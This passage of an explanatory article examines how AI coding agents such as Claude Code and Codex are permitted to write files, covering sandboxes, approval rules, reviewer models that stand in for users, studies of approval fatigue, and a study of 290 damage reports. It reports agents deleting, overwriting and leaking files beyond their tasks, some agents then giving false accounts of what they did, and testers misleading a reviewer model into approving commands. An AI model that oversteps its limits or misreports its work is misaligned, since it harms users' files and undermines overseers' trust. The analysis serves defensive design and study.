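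Any failure while the virtual machine started made Cowork unusable. The agent ran inside the virtual machine, so it couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host but kept running code in the virtual machine.

It also moved local MCP servers out of the guest. Updates to the guest could break software that the servers needed, and the servers were harder to audit there. Some couldn't work in the guest at all because they had to connect to a program on the host, such as a database.

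Companies that had joined during the preview were still waiting for the new design in June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*.

Anthropic judges the effect on security to be minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that Claude's code can reach. That is right about code, but the built-in file tools lost some protection. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, they run on the host, where Claude Desktop checks each request against the connected folders. In the old design, a request for `minutes.docx` would have failed because the virtual machine had no such file. Now the process that handles the request can reach the file, and Claude is kept out only if the check is correct, for example by following symbolic links first. Local MCP servers are even less restricted, as in Claude Code.

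In the company version on Windows, if Ana connects a folder on a USB stick, Claude can edit its files with the built-in tools, which run on the host. Shell commands can't find the files because those commands run in the guest, which doesn't mount removable drives. Anthropic suggests copying the files to a local folder first.

Approval rules also have to cover both the file-editing tools and the shell. Anthropic warns that if a company requires approval only for the Write and Edit tools, shell commands can still change files without a prompt.

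Companies with this version can require the tools to run inside the virtual machine again. The setting is off by default because it slows file access and blocks tools that need programs on the host. These drawbacks seem minor for work on a folder of receipts, but a company whose staff connect Claude to a local database couldn't accept them.

### Start-up, batteries and blind security software

A virtual machine has to boot a whole operating system, so it uses more resources than the sandboxes that macOS and Linux provide, and more can break. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists two faults on Windows. The service that runs the machine may be missing or stopped, and the machine's disk image can fail to download if Windows saves new content on a second drive. Since the redesign, file and web tools keep working when the machine is down, but shell commands return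 "workspace unavailable".

Isolation also hides the agent's activity from a company's security team. Many employers install *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software, which monitors staff computers for signs of an attack. From the host, this software detects Cowork's virtual machine as one process and can't inspect what happens inside. In May, Anthropic offered event logs that administrators could collect afterwards, but admitted this wasn't live monitoring.

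By November, companies could install their own EDR sensor for Cowork through a beta option. The sensor restores some visibility, but it is another program that gets special treatment, since the list of sites that companies can set for Cowork's network access doesn't apply to it.

Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic said ordinary users disliked losing disk space, battery power and speed to the local machine, and having work stop when they closed their laptops (Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*).

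Anthropic responded by moving the virtual machine to its own servers. Since 6 October 2026, new tasks on its Pro and Max plans have run in the cloud, and people with the newest version of the app can't choose to run them locally. Existing desktop deployments on company plans can still run tasks locally.

In a cloud session, a shell command can't directly access Ana's disk. When Claude needs one of her files, it sends a request to Claude Desktop on her laptop, which checks that she has connected the folder and then carries out the request. A runaway command is therefore much less dangerous to her files, but the app's check is more important because every ordinary file edit now depends on it. The contents of any file Claude opens also go to Anthropic's servers for processing. If Ana closes the desktop app, Claude can't reach her folders.

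### Saving a file through another program

In March 2026, Anthropic let Claude click and type in the user's own programs. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that this feature has no sandbox between Claude and those programs.

Suppose Ana has connected only the `club-accounts` folder but lets Claude use her spreadsheet program. Claude could choose Open in the program's menu, pick `household.xlsx` from another folder, change it and click Save. The spreadsheet program writes the file with Ana's rights, so the mounted folder doesn't limit the write. The agent program also has no path to check, because the action it carries out is a click on the screen.

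This also undermines treating a file selection as permission, because if an agent can click in Apple's open panel, a person may not have made the selection.

Anthropic's main restriction on screen control is that Claude asks permission before it uses a program for the first time. Users can also put programs on a blocklist, and Claude Desktop then automatically refuses requests to use them. Some programs, such as those for share trading and cryptocurrency, are off limits by default. Team and Enterprise plans don't offer screen control.

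Permission for a program is much broader than permission for a folder. It may be narrow enough for a calculator, but permission to use a file manager could let Claude move or delete almost anything Ana can. An action in an allowed program can also affect one that Ana hasn't allowed. For example, if Claude clicks a link in an allowed email program, the link may open in a browser that isn't allowed. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the browser window, but can't stop the link from opening.

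Two other safeguards make harmful writes less likely without ruling them out. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky operations, including changing or deleting files, when it uses the screen. Cowork also tries more precise tools first and uses the screen only when it has no suitable connector and can't do the job in a browser.

On a laptop that runs Cowork locally, the limit on a write therefore depends on how Claude makes it:

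| How Claude changes a file | Which process writes it | What limits the write |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tool | Claude Desktop | Its own check of the connected folders |
| Shell command | A program in the guest | The mounted folders and their modes |
| Local MCP server | The server, on the host | The server's own code and Ana's rights |
| Clicking in another program | That program | Permission for the program, then Ana's rights |

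Microsoft's Copilot Actions better limits what the agent can change by clicking in other programs. The agent works under its own Windows account, so clicking Save in one shouldn't change a file outside the folders Ana has shared. But she has to share all six of her main personal folders or none, whereas with Cowork's file tools and commands she can share `club-accounts` alone.

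## 2025 to 2026: Which writes are allowed, asked about or refused

A folder limit applies equally to every file in the folder. Ana may be happy for an agent to correct a web page in `club-site` without asking, but not to rewrite the project's version history, which is stored in the same folder. Agent programs therefore add rules for which writes to allow, which to ask about and which to refuse.

Approval requests no longer always go to the user. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Code asked the user about every edit. But by November 2026, according to Anthropic, new sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in *auto mode*, in which a reviewer model decides most of these requests. Users can switch back to *Manual mode* to decide for themselves.

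### The order of the rules

For an edit with a built-in file tool, Claude Code's order amounts to this:

```
                                  Auto mode          Manual mode
1. a deny rule matches            refuse             refuse
2. an ask rule matches            ask the user       ask the user
3. the path is protected          ask the reviewer   ask the user
4. an allow rule matches          allow              allow
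5. the file is in the workspace   allow              ask the user
6. anything else                  ask the reviewer   ask the user
```

The check for protected paths comes before the allow rules, so adding `Edit(.git/**)` to the allow list changes nothing.

Codex's newer permission profiles work differently. Suppose again that Ana denies access to the `accounts` folder but allows changes to one file in it:

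```
"accounts" = "deny"               # no reading or writing here
"accounts/draft.csv" = "write"    # except for this file
```

Claude Code would refuse to edit the draft under equivalent rules. Codex allows it because a rule for a narrower path overrides one for a broader path, regardless of their order in the file. If two rules name the same path, "deny" overrides "write", and "write" overrides "read". Giving narrower paths priority fits how people think about folders, but it also means that somebody can exempt part of a folder from a broad refusal by adding a narrower rule.

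Claude Code accepts one kind of exception to a deny rule. For example, a user could deny edits to all `.csv` files and then add a pattern starting with `!` to exempt `draft.csv`. An exemption can't allow edits in a folder that a rule blocks as a whole. It also applies only to rules from the same settings source, so a downloaded project can't use one to cancel a company's rule.

### Requests about paths and requests about commands

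An approval request for a path covers one file, while a request for a command such as `npm run clean` covers every write the command causes. Anthropic explains that a rule allowing a command doesn't cover a file the command redirects its output to, so the file must be checked separately.

In Codex, path rules control what a command can change inside the sandbox, while command rules allow, prompt for or forbid running commands outside it. OpenAI suggests command rules when a workflow needs a specific exception, but if a command only needs to write to one more folder, adding that folder as a writable root is safer.

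### Files inside the workspace that steer other programs

OpenAI advises treating writes to scripts, build steps and shell start-up files as sensitive, because people or tools may later run those files outside the sandbox.

The `.git` folder holds the project's earlier versions, which Ana would need to undo an agent's mistakes. It can also hold *Git hooks*, small programs that Git runs at set moments, such as just before it records a new version. An unwanted write to this folder could destroy the history or make Ana's next Git command run a program she never chose.

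Editors keep similar instructions in the project. VS Code's `.vscode` folder can contain *tasks*, which are commands for the editor to run. When VS Code runs a task, the command has Ana's full access and isn't restricted by the agent's limits.

The agent's own settings need protection because, Anthropic warns, a command able to edit them could grant itself permissions, or add a hook or local server that Claude Code then starts outside the sandbox. Claude Code exempts some files in its `.claude` folders from this protection, such as the current session's plans and the agent's memory notes, because it has to update them in normal use.

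Claude Code's full list also covers settings for package managers, build tools and the checks that run before a commit, and it is still growing. The September 2026 version in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* did not include the folders from which Claude Code loads certain mods or the stored copy of an organisation's rules, but both had been added by November. Hardy objected to blocking files by name for much the same reason.

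No such list can be complete, either. Neither product protects `package.json`, where npm looks up "clean", although a change there also determines what another program will run. Agents edit `package.json` in ordinary work, for instance to add a library, so protecting it would cause many approval requests.

Codex has a much shorter list. In May 2026, OpenAI named only `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex`, which leaves editor tasks unprotected. Ana could add them, and her login keys, with a profile of her own:

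```
default_permissions = "careful-edit"

[permissions.careful-edit]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.careful-edit.filesystem]
"~/.ssh" = "deny"

[permissions.careful-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".vscode" = "read"
```

The `extends` line carries over the built-in protections, which a profile written from scratch may lack. On Windows, Codex's weaker "unelevated" sandbox can't enforce every combination of readable and writable folders, and Codex refuses a policy the sandbox can't enforce.

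Protecting files can block ordinary Git commands. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so a commit, which records a new version of the project, has to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's optional sandbox blocks changes only to the hooks and the configuration file in `.git`, so ordinary commits work. But it also blocks changes to the agent's skills and settings, and no setting exempts any of these paths. If Ana switches to another version of her project and Git has to replace one of those files, the command fails, and she has to approve a run outside the sandbox or type the command herself.

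### Start-up files, keys, system folders and the registry

For a sensitive file outside the workspace, the choice between asking and refusing should depend on how often a legitimate task needs the write and whether the user can judge it.

Installers often add a line to a shell start-up file so the shell can find a new program. Refusing all such writes would block ordinary work, but the added line will run each time Ana opens a terminal. Showing her the line and asking for approval is a reasonable compromise.

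Ana logs in to other computers with the private keys in `.ssh`. An agent hardly ever has a good reason to rewrite one, and a mistake could lock her out of a server, so refusal is the better rule here. Neither product refuses these writes by default. Claude Code's protected list includes `.bashrc`, a common shell start-up file, but not `.ssh`, so a careless allow rule could let the agent edit the keys without a prompt. In Claude Code, a deny rule for *reading* `~/.ssh/**` also stops the ordinary edit and write tools there.

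When an agent asks Ana to approve a write to a system folder, her approval usually has no effect because her account lacks the rights to write there. Refusing these writes is simpler, and she can make the rare legitimate change herself.

A per-user start-up entry in the registry deserves the same caution as a line in a shell start-up file, but it has no file path for a rule to match. The agent program can ask the user to approve the command that changes the entry, but only the operating system can reliably refuse the write.

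Claude Code has a stricter rule for deleting *critical paths*, which include the top of the disk, the home folder and the workspace itself. If Claude Code recognises that an `rm` or `rmdir` command targets one of these paths, no allow rule can approve it. The same restriction covers commands that delete everything under a folder named by a variable, because they would target the whole disk if the variable were empty.

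In auto mode, a terminal user gets two minutes to answer before Claude Code refuses the deletion. After three unanswered requests in a session, it refuses further ones immediately until the user sends a new message. In every mode, Claude Code refuses, without asking, to delete system folders or the home folder with PowerShell's own deletion command. Anthropic warns that the `rm` check can miss commands and doesn't replace a sandbox.

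### Seven writes compared

The table shows how these defaults apply to seven writes if Ana has accepted Codex's `workspace-write` mode and added no rules of her own. In Claude Code, the first six writes use a built-in file tool. The last uses a shell command on Windows.

| Write | Codex | What blocks it without approval | Claude Code in auto mode | What blocks it without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
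| Source file, `club-site/index.html` | Allowed | Nothing | Allowed | Nothing |
| Git settings, `club-site/.git/config` | Refused in the sandbox; the agent can ask to go outside | Operating system | Reviewer decides | Agent program |
| Editor task, `club-site/.vscode/tasks.json` | Allowed | Nothing | Reviewer decides | Agent program |
| Shell start-up file, `~/.bashrc` | Asks | Operating system | Reviewer decides | Agent program |
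| SSH key, `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Asks | Operating system | Reviewer decides | Agent program |
| System folder, `/etc/hosts` | Asks | Operating system, which also checks Ana's rights after approval | Reviewer decides | Agent program; the operating system then checks Ana's rights |
| Ana's `Run` key in the registry | Refused in the sandbox; the agent can ask to go outside | Operating system | Reviewer decides | Agent program |

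In Manual mode, Claude Code would ask Ana about all seven, including the web page.

Claude Code has stricter controls on the editor task, but a script can still change `tasks.json` without a separate check unless the sandbox is on. On native Windows, where Claude Code has no sandbox, nothing further protects the `Run` key once the reviewer or Ana has approved the command.

Users can also set an agent to refuse actions it would otherwise ask about. Codex has a *granular* approval policy that still shows users some kinds of approval request and automatically rejects others. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode refuses nearly everything that would otherwise prompt the user, which suits overnight jobs.

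### How long an approval lasts

An approval can cover one action, the rest of the session, or every later session. In Claude Code, a plain "Yes" covers one action, and a broader approval for file edits ends with the session. But "don't ask again" for a shell command normally saves a permanent rule, which applies to future sessions anywhere in the same Git repository. Approvals can therefore last longest for shell commands, where Ana can see the least about which files will change.

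Claude Code offers a longer-lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would allow. If a user approves a chain of commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five, so that each rule can match later commands on its own. In versions before 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file request approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment.

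A saved approval is too broad if it matches actions that the user didn't have in mind. `git log *` allows one kind of Git command, while `git *` allows them all. `git * main` can also be too broad, because the star can stand for an option that makes Git run another program. Claude Code warns about such a rule at start-up.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that cover every shell command, any Python command or a package manager's "run" commands, and restores them afterwards. This suggests that Anthropic considers such rules too risky. A rule for `npm test` stays in force. Even an exact rule can become too broad, because approval of `npm run clean` still applies after somebody rewrites the script.

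Refusals given in conversation can also stop applying. If Ana tells Claude not to touch the `accounts` folder, the reviewer model treats that as a reason to block. But it rereads the conversation to find the instruction, and Claude Code may drop the message when it condenses a long session. A deny rule still applies after the session is condensed.

### Rules that users cannot relax

In Claude Code, company administrators can distribute *managed settings*, which override the user's settings, the project's settings and options typed at start-up. Administrators can use them to disable auto mode and the mode that skips permission prompts. The `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every other settings source. Without it, employees can still add stricter rules, because a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other.

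Administrators have less control over writable folders. Claude Code combines the lists of writable folders from different settings files, and no setting lets only administrators change the list. An employee can therefore add a folder in personal settings even where the company requires the sandbox. Employees can also add commands that run outside the sandbox.

Administrators can list the permission profiles that Codex users may choose. Codex then refuses every other profile, including built-in ones and any added in later versions. Users will probably complain if an administrator forgets a profile, but that is better than a new profile giving everyone full access.

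A downloaded project may also contain rules written by someone Ana doesn't know. Claude Code applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, because they can only restrict the agent. In an interactive session, it applies the allow rules only after Ana accepts a dialog that lists them. Project settings can't start a session in the mode that skips permission prompts.

### Approval rules at a science gateway

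One deployment shows how administrators chose such rules for several agents at once. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe a website through which scientists build and run large computations on shared computers. Each user gets a separate environment with a choice of coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The agents act under the user's own identity, and the Studio configures each agent's built-in permission system with the same policy:

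| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read logs, check progress, search documentation | Allow |
| Edit files in the user's workflow and data folders | Allow |
| Write anywhere else in the home folder | Always ask |
| Submit a computation to the shared computers | Always ask |

The last two rules came from experience with the system. Writing to a shell start-up file or the agent's own settings without asking the user could change the agent's permissions. Thareja and colleagues therefore require approval for writes anywhere in the home folder outside the two working folders. This avoids the need for a list of protected names, but it leads to some unnecessary questions.

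Submitting a computation needs approval even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands. The paper doesn't explain why it treats submission as higher-risk, but a submission uses shared computing time in the user's name, and deleting a file afterwards doesn't recover that time.

Thareja and colleagues call this level of autonomy "approve". It falls between "assist", in which the agent only makes suggestions, and "autopilot", in which it acts without asking. They would move an action such as resubmitting a repaired computation to autopilot only if there were evidence that agents do it reliably without correction. The Studio records what happens after each failed run and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion helped, but it had collected no answers when they wrote the paper.

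In one case, an agent repaired the software for a reconstruction of black-hole images and, with the user's approval, reran it successfully. This shows that the process can work, but not that the approval requests prevented any mistakes. Most users so far have been the system's developers and their collaborators.

### What a request should show

An approval request is useful only if Ana can tell what she would be approving. For a file, she needs to see the real path, the operation and the change.

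The real path matters because of symbolic links. Suppose `club-site/editor` is a link to the folder that holds Ana's editor settings. Claude Code checks both the path in the tool call and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if it matches both, while a deny rule applies if it matches either. If the write would land outside the workspace and no allow rule covers it, Claude Code asks Ana for approval, even in auto mode, and shows her the real destination. Before opening the approved file, the tool checks that the path still leads to the same place.

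A request with everything she needs might look like this:

```
Edit a file outside the workspace

Requested path   club-site/editor/settings.json
Real path        /home/ana/.config/editor/settings.json
Operation        change one line in an existing file

  before         "formatOnSave": false
  after          "formatOnSave": true

Allow once  |  Allow this file for this session  |  Refuse
```

An approval request should name the operation, because "write" can mean creating a file, replacing all of its contents or deleting it. A deletion request should show how many files would be deleted and whether Ana can get them back. A request to change the registry should show the full key, the name of the value, and its old and new contents.

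Prompts for shell commands can rarely give this much detail. Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and an offer to stop asking about `npm test *`, but it can't list the files that will change. The most useful substitute is to show which folders the command can write to and whether it will run inside the sandbox. Claude Code does part of this by adding "unsandboxed" to the prompt's title when a command would run outside the sandbox.

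## 2025 to 2026: What users do with approval requests, and models that answer for them

An approval request doesn't protect Ana if she approves it without reading, even if it shows the real path, the operation and the exact change. Anthropic and OpenAI came to think that users often do this, so they asked people for approval less often. They first let more actions run inside a sandbox, then had a reviewer model answer many of the remaining requests.

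### How often people approve

Usage data from Claude Code showed that people approved about 93% of permission requests, which Anthropic attributes to approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Fatigue probably explains only part of the difference between how users treat requests and plans, because a plan is easier to judge than a shell command, and people may reject a plan just because they want something different.

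Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. User review was also a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 damage reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

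Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic thinks they have moved from checking each step to stepping in when the agent goes wrong. Stepping in can work during a long series of edits, but it works badly for a deletion, which may finish before anyone reacts.

A sandbox reduces the number of requests without relying on anyone's attention. The 84% cut in permission prompts comes from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic doesn't say how many people the figure covers or which requests disappeared. Users whose work needs more access outside the workspace would probably see a smaller cut.

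### What the approval rate leaves out

None of these figures shows how many harmful actions people approved. Suppose Ana gets 1,000 requests over 20 working days, and assume that 1% of them would do harm. Her approval rate is 99% if she refuses only the ten harmful requests, and 100% if she approves everything without looking. A few refusals for other reasons, such as a badly chosen file name, would hide that one-point difference.

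The number that matters is:

```
harmful actions approved = requests × share harmful × (1 − share caught)
```

If Ana catches 20% of harmful requests, she approves 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 8 of them. An 84% cut leaves her with 8 requests a day, or 160 in all. How much that helps depends on which requests disappear and whether she reads the rest more carefully:

| | Requests | Harmful requests | Share caught | Harmful actions approved | Harmful actions run without a request |
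|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| Only harmless requests disappear | 160 | 10 | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| Only harmless requests disappear, and Ana reads more carefully | 160 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| Harmful requests disappear in the same proportion | 160 | 1.6 | 20% | 1.3 | 8.4 |

In the second row, the cut saves Ana time but prevents no harm. In the last row, she approves far fewer harmful actions, but about eight other harmful actions run inside the sandbox without a request and can still damage files in `club-site`.

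### How many harmful requests people catch

The share of harmful requests that users catch is the hardest of these numbers to measure, because somebody has to know which requests were harmful. Anthropic measured it by paying 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

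Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, although people who got through 50 requests may also have been less careful from the start. The testers also had little reason to worry because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. People probably do better with their own files, but the setting alone doesn't easily explain a result this low.

Better information helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. In one of their examples, the user has told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asks to send `report.csv`. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four designs:

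| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this further gain was uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than a real user would, which may have kept them alert.

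The best design took twice as long as the short description, but fewer requests would reduce the total time. At 33 seconds each, 50 requests would take Ana almost half an hour a day, while eight would take under five minutes.

Cutting the number of requests may not be enough to make people careful, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond the task. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending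 information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Requests per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model handles some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The second group is close to the second row of Ana's example, since only harmless requests disappeared. Its members were no better at refusing the remaining requests. But 18 requests in a couple of minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the study is weak evidence of how a programmer would respond to the hundredth request of the day.

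Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Their "never" rules automatically blocked 31 overreaching actions. Perhaps people trusted a request more because it came from a rule they had set, but Yan didn't test this. Some of the group also joined after random assignment had ended.

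Habit isn't the only reason people approve requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving them because of pressure to deliver work as well as fatigue, so repeated approval shouldn't count as evidence of growing trust. One interviewee who refused several requests saw the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

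### What the reviewer models read and decide

A reviewer model doesn't get tired, but it has to infer from the conversation what the user wanted. Claude Code's auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, came out in April 2026 but is off by default.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| When it reviews | Most shell commands, and edits outside the workspace or to protected paths | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, including edits outside the writable roots |
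| What it reads | The user's messages, the project's instruction file, and the agent's tool calls except simple lookups | A shortened conversation, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results |
| Can it look things up? | No, though Claude Code tells it about unsaved Git changes before some deletions | Yes, with read-only checks, though it rarely does |
| After a refusal | The agent tries another way | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
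| After repeated refusals | Returns to asking the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why auto mode's reviewer doesn't read tool results or the agent's explanations. Tool results may contain a prompt injection, and the agent's explanations may make a bad action seem justified. As a result, when Claude deletes a file it found in a search, the reviewer can't read the search results and may not have enough information to tell whose file it is. Codex's reviewer can read them, but is more exposed to hidden instructions.

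Auto mode decides in two stages. A quick check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. By default, auto mode blocks many commands, including those that would permanently destroy files that existed before the session. A user can override most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, while "force-push this branch" does.

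Codex's reviewer rates an action's risk and how clearly the user authorised it. According to OpenAI, it refuses critical-risk actions, requires enough authorisation for high-risk ones, and can approve low-risk and medium-risk ones if its policy allows them. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

Some requests still go to the user. In auto mode, these include the writes through symbolic links described earlier, commands that match one of Ana's ask rules, and tools whose makers require a person's consent. Ana can also retry a blocked action by approving it herself. In Codex, the user must still give permission for the agent to control another program on the screen. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how she can approve a refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

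### Misses and false alarms

A *miss* here is an action that the reviewer should have stopped but approved, and a *false alarm* is a legitimate action that it blocked. The published rates vary enormously:

| Test | Reviewer | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that went too far; 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Auto mode | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | Auto mode | 11% | Not given |
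| OpenAI: invented cases of agents going too far | Auto-review | 9.7% | Not given |
| Yang and colleagues: requests that left the limits unstated | Auto mode | 54% | 37% |
| | Auto-review | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues: the same actions with the limits stated | Auto mode | 8% | 2% |
| | Auto-review | 20–26% | 3% |

The claim that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions comes from the first row. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

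The study of paid testers, which gives the most direct comparison with people, found that auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

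Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect in Codex with 10,000 actions. The sandbox handles 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approves 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue four times and stops to ask the user three times. This explains how sessions could stop for a person about 200 times less often. But the reviewer's 99.1% approval rate on real requests, like the 93% rate for people, doesn't show how many of the approved actions were harmful.

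The worst results come from an independent test of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately incomplete instructions. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying that only their own files should go. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer could have known those rules, so 54% and 93% are poor estimates of how often the products fail in normal use. The figures do show what happens when users mean something narrower than what they wrote.

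Stronger reviewer models didn't solve the problem. Codex's reviewer missed 82 of 84 actions with a stronger model, up from 77. Adding one sentence about the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, helped the reviewers much more. It also helped the agents themselves. When they repeated the tasks with the sentence included, none of them proposed an action outside the limits. However, the researchers took these sentences from the correct answers, and real users will leave things out.

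Even with stated limits, Codex's reviewer in one run approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as medium-risk and poorly authorised, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. This fits OpenAI's rule, which requires clear authorisation only for high-risk actions. The reviewer could therefore rate a deletion as poorly authorised because Ana hadn't asked for it, and still approve it.

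### When a person should still decide

The case for sending users fewer approval requests is strong where the alternative is a tired user or no review. People missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Frequent requests also push users towards broad allow rules or modes with no checks. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer.

Reviewer models compare much less favourably with a careful user. Anthropic accepts that someone who checks every action properly may lose protection by switching to auto mode, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes systems. Willison objected in March 2026 that a model's protection is inherently unpredictable, and preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. These are good reasons to keep the sandbox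 on when using a reviewer model, but a sandbox can't distinguish the files Ana wants to keep from the others in the workspace.

The reviewer often can't either. Auto mode doesn't check ordinary edits made in the workspace with built-in file tools, because Anthropic expects users to review them through version control. That is reasonable for code, but it doesn't protect a folder of contracts or photographs with no version history, where an unwanted change may be permanent.

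A write should therefore reach Ana when a mistake would be hard to undo and only she knows whether she wanted it. Replacing a signed contract meets both conditions, while editing a web page that Git can restore meets neither. In Claude Code she could keep auto mode for most work and add two ask rules:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Edit(contracts/**)", "Bash(rm *)"]
  }
}
```

The first rule makes Claude Code ask before it edits a contract with its built-in tools, and the second makes it ask before it runs an `rm` command. A script that deletes files itself could still run without triggering either rule. The second rule also makes Claude Code ask before deleting worthless temporary files, and if that happens many times a day, Ana will probably start approving requests without reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing in each request whether the user could undo the action,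 which would help her notice the few deletions that need her attention.

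## 2026: A study of 290 damage reports and a file system that holds changes for review

With staging, a shell command runs first, and its changes wait in a separate store until the user has seen them and accepts or discards them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that works this way and presented it in 2026 at SOSP, a conference on operating systems. They named it YoloFS after "YOLO mode", a nickname for running an agent without approval requests. They based the design on their study of 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files.

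### How the researchers gathered the reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most are GitHub issues (205), and the rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). They cover 13 agent programs, mainly Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28).

The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the remaining 290 reports, they classed 158 as incidents, which caused confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which somebody demonstrated an attack. The other 83 describe weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. The study's figures on harm cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, while its figures on causes cover all 290 reports.

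To define the categories, the researchers labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with theirs on the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions. They don't report how often the agent agreed with them, so small differences between categories may not be reliable.

### What the agents did

| | Reports with a known answer | Result |
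|---|---|---|
| Harmful operation | 207 | Write 44%, delete 39%, leak 17% |
| Place of the harm | 205 | Project 58%, system files 15%, other user files 14%, secrets 13% |
| Agent's reaction | 152 | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| User's awareness | 201 | Noticed at once 83%, noticed later 10%, never noticed 8% |
| Recovery | 180 | Easy 31%, took real effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

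(The numbers of reports come from an April version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues.)

So 42% of the harm reached outside the project. A workspace limit on writes could have prevented roughly that much at most, and probably less, because the 42% includes cases where agents read or leaked secrets. The other 58% happened inside the project, where a workspace limit normally lets the agent write.

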